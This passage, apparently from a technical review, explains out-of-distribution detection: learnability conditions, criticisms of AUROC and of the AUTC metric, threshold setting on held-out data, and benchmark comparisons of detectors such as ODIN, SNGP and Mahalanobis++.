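- **A gap of known size.** If every anomaly is more than a distance τ from every possible normal input, a detector can accept whatever lies within τ of a training example and never miss. This is nearest-neighbour distance with the threshold set by assumption. Garov and Chaudhuri prove that it learns non-uniformly, and uniformly if the normal region also has a known maximum width.
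- **Smooth densities.** The same conclusions hold without a gap if the regions don't overlap and either the normal or the OOD density changes only gradually, with known limits on how fast. Anomalies can't then pile up on one value like the broken sensor's.
- **A convex normal region.** This helps only if normal inputs have a density, so that they can't concentrate on the edge. Learning is then non-uniform.
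- **A few possible normal distributions.** Fang and colleagues show that detection is learnable in a bounded input space exactly when, for each normal distribution, one detector comes close to the lowest false-alarm loss and the lowest miss loss for all the anomalies that might accompany it.
- **Finitely many possible inputs.** Detection is learnable for non-overlapping distributions if the network is large enough.

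Digital images meet the last condition, but a 32-by-32-pixel colour image has 256³⁰⁷² possible values, so the theorem gives no useful sample size. A gap is more realistic when the anomalies look nothing like the normal data, such as street scenes sent to a classifier of handwritten digits. Even then, if normal inputs filled a ten-dimensional cube with sides ten times as long as τ, covering it would take at least 3.9 billion training examples. In practice, detectors rely on networks whose features place normal inputs in a much smaller region.

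Anomalies that closely resemble normal inputs are harder. Fang and colleagues leave open a general theory of this case, and the smooth-density result covers only part of it. A false-alarm guarantee holds without any of these conditions because it concerns only normal inputs. The impossibility results assume that no labelled anomalies are available, so they don't apply to methods that use such labels.

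Because no detector is best against every OOD distribution, *GradPCA* (Seleznova, Chou and colleagues, 2025) proposes that detectors instead aim to learn the region where normal inputs occur and flag everything outside it. This target doesn't depend on the anomalies, but a detector that reached it would still miss any anomaly inside the region.

### Choosing a score by its AUROC

Developers usually choose between scores by AUROC, which requires no threshold. *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2023) criticizes benchmarks for computing AUROC separately for each OOD dataset, as though the threshold could change with the kind of anomaly, when a deployed detector has one threshold for all of them.

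The two detectors tested, ODIN and SNGP, both used CIFAR-10 as normal data. ODIN adjusts a classifier's softmax probabilities and slightly alters each image before scoring it. SNGP trains the network so that distances between its features reflect distances between images. The last column uses a threshold at which false alarms and misses were equal on a separate OOD set, CIFAR-100. This threshold gave 19.6% false alarms for ODIN and 16.2% for SNGP.

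| Detector | OOD images | AUROC | Misses at 5% false alarms | Misses at the CIFAR-100 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ODIN | Tiny ImageNet | 99.1% | 4.3% | 0.5% |
| ODIN | LSUN scenes | 97.9% | 11.4% | 1.9% |
| ODIN | House numbers | 89.9% | 50.9% | 17.0% |
| SNGP | Tiny ImageNet | 97.4% | 14.1% | 3.2% |
| SNGP | LSUN scenes | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.9% |
| SNGP | House numbers | 99.1% | 5.0% | 0.8% |

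At the same threshold, ODIN missed about 4% of one kind of anomaly and 51% of another, so an average over datasets would hide a serious weakness. But in these results, a lower AUROC went with more misses at 5% false alarms, apart from a negligible difference between the two best SNGP results.

#### The area under the threshold curve

AUROC also ignores how far apart the normal and OOD scores are. Two detectors can both reach 100% even if one leaves a wide gap between the two groups and the other almost none. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues prefer the wide gap because a slightly misplaced threshold then does little harm. They propose measuring this separation with the area under the threshold curve (AUTC). With scores scaled between 0 and 1, AUTC is the average of the area under the false-alarm rate and the area under the miss rate, both plotted against the threshold. Lower is better. In two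 simulated examples with a perfect AUROC, AUTC was 5% for the wide gap and 43% for the narrow one.

AUTC is simpler than its definition suggests. The area under the miss rate equals the mean OOD score, and the area under the false-alarm rate equals one minus the mean normal score. Therefore

AUTC = ½ × (1 − (mean normal score − mean OOD score)).

AUTC depends only on the two means, so a developer can change it by rescaling the scores. In the Gaussian example, an increasing function that sends nearly all scores above −0.25 close to 1 and nearly all scores below it close to 0 gives an AUTC of about 7.5%. An increasing function that squeezes every score towards 0.5 gives almost 50%. Both functions preserve the order of the scores, so a conformal detector makes the same decisions with either one.

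Humblot-Renaux and colleagues acknowledge that AUTC changes with such transformations and weights the two errors equally. They recommend reporting it with both error rates at a fixed threshold. AUTC may help someone who sets a threshold by eye on a fixed scale, but it is a poor guide for anyone who plans to use a conformal wrapper.

#### Good scores with bad thresholds

Khosla and Gangadharaiah (2022), in *Evaluating the Practical Utility of Confidence-score based Techniques*, show that a detector can have a high AUROC and still be useless. They studied dialogue systems that sort customers' messages by purpose and should flag those with an unfamiliar purpose. They first set the threshold on the validation data they had used to tune the classifier, then repeated the test with a third of the normal validation messages kept back for setting the threshold. The table shows the results for CLINC,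 a dataset with 150 purposes.

| Score | AUROC with either threshold | Accuracy, reused data | Accuracy, separate data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | About 97% | 90.1% | 90.9% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 98% | 83.7% | 92.1% |
| Cosine similarity | 97% | 52.3% | 91.8% |

The pattern was similar on the other six datasets. Khosla and Gangadharaiah suggest that the classifier slightly overfitted the validation messages, which made them look more normal than new ones. Cosine similarity, which compares each message with the closest validation message, probably also matched each validation message with itself, which would explain its AUROC of 100% on the validation data. AUROC on the test data hardly changed between the two procedures, so it did not show that the first threshold was bad.

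#### The case for AUROC

AUROC is still useful for comparing scores. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) defends it because it doesn't depend on one choice of threshold. *OOD-RL-Bench* adds that it uses only the ranking and, unlike measures based on precision (the share of flags that are right), doesn't change with the share of anomalies. These properties suit conformal wrappers, and rescaling the scores can't improve AUROC.

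Users still have to check what the comparison measures. In a simulated moon-landing task, *OOD-RL-Bench* labelled the later part of normal runs as anomalous, and one detector reached an AUROC of 81%, presumably because its score changed as a run went on. When the benchmark compared normal and disturbed runs at matching times, the same detector averaged 54% across the tests.

The better argument against relying on AUROC alone is that most of the area comes from false-alarm rates that no operator would accept. Someone who plans to run a detector at a 5% false-alarm rate should compare detectors by their power at that rate. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a set of medical imaging benchmarks, uses AUROC as its main measure but also reports the error at a threshold that accepts 95% of normal images. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) reports both AUROC and power at a fixed false-alarm rate.

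### Current scores at the same false-alarm rate

Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 21 scores on eight classifiers in September 2026. The table shows some of their results on Fi-ImageNet-1k at a 5% false alarm rate. ResNet50 is an older network trained only on ImageNet. EVA02-L is larger, was trained on other images first, and was the most accurate classifier in the study. ReAct caps unusually large feature values before calculating the energy score. Mahalanobis++, Müller and Hein's version of the Mahalanobis score, rescales every feature vector to length one.

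| Score | ResNet50: anomalies caught | ResNet50: AUROC | EVA02-L: anomalies caught | EVA02-L: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 14.2% | 71.8% | 29.5% | 74.4% |
| Energy | 11.1% | 71.5% | 32.8% | 68.9% |
| Energy with ReAct | 3.1% | 54.5% | 33.3% | 70.4% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 8.5% | 54.1% | 24.7% | 78.3% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 9.0% | 61.5% | 33.3% | 83.3% |
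| Mahalanobis++ | 17.7% | 70.4% | 35.0% | 83.8% |

On EVA02-L, Mahalanobis distance and energy with ReAct caught the same share of anomalies, although their AUROCs differed by 13 points. Nearest-neighbour distance had a higher AUROC than the energy score but caught fewer anomalies. On ResNet50, energy with ReAct had an AUROC above 50% but caught only 3.1% of anomalies, fewer than flagging 5% of all images at random would catch. Differences of one or two points may be due to chance, because the standard error with 655 images can be almost two points.

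The best score also depends on the network. Mahalanobis distance did worse than maximum softmax probability on ResNet50 but better on EVA02-L. Seleznova and colleagues likewise found that scores that measure distance from a regular region of features did best with networks pretrained on broad data, while scores that detect abnormal behaviour, such as low confidence, were more competitive with networks trained only on the task. *RankOOD* (2025) reports an AUROC of 69% for Mahalanobis distance and 78% for maximum softmax probability, with CIFAR-100 as normal data.

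A poor match between score and network can reverse the ranking. *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection* (2026) compares scores on two sets of images that resemble ImageNet classes. Relative Mahalanobis distance, which subtracts the distance to the average of all the training data, averaged an AUROC of 80%. GradNorm, which uses the size of the network's gradients, averaged 39%, so it tended to rank anomalies as more normal than normal images.

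The kind of anomaly matters more than any of these choices. With EVA02-L and Mahalanobis++, the detector caught 94% of the anomalies in OpenImage-O, a varied collection of photographs, and 83% in NINCO, but 35% in Fi-ImageNet-1k.

Some apparent misses are mistakes in the test data. Rozumnyi and colleagues compared 11 popular OOD datasets with smaller samples from which other researchers had removed every image containing an ImageNet object. The average miss rate of the best score for each dataset fell from 22.6% to 12.2%. On one collection of species photographs, it fell from 40% to 15%. Developers should therefore inspect the accepted "anomalies" before replacing a score.

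### When to work on the score and when on the threshold

A developer with some example anomalies can find out whether a better threshold would help. At each threshold, the developer subtracts the share of normal inputs that the detector flags from the share of anomalies it flags. If the largest difference is 30 points, no threshold with a 5% false-alarm rate can catch more than about 35% of anomalies like these. The developer should then look for a better score, richer features or information about the anomalies.

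In the CIFAR-10 test, ODIN missed 51% of the house numbers at 5% false alarms. Moving its threshold reduced misses to 17% but raised false alarms to nearly 20%. Switching to SNGP instead reduced misses to 5% with no extra false alarms. On Tiny ImageNet, though, the switch raised misses from 4% to 14%, so a developer would want to test several kinds of anomaly before switching. Labelled anomalies that arrive during use can improve the score directly, as they did with ASAT.

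The threshold deserves attention first when the detector's actual false-alarm rate is far from the intended one, as it probably was with the dialogue systems. Keeping a third of the normal validation messages separate is a small change, and it raised accuracy on CLINC by up to 40 percentage points without a new score. The threshold also deserves attention first when the calibration set is small, because a guarantee for one particular detector then leads to many extra misses. Collecting more normal data may then help as much as a better score.

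With a thousand or more clean calibration inputs, improving the threshold further gains little. At that size, choosing the stronger guarantee over the average one changes misses in the Gaussian example by only about two percentage points. The choice of score made a larger difference on EVA02-L, where the share of anomalies caught ranged from 13% with the worst of the 21 scores to 35% with the best.
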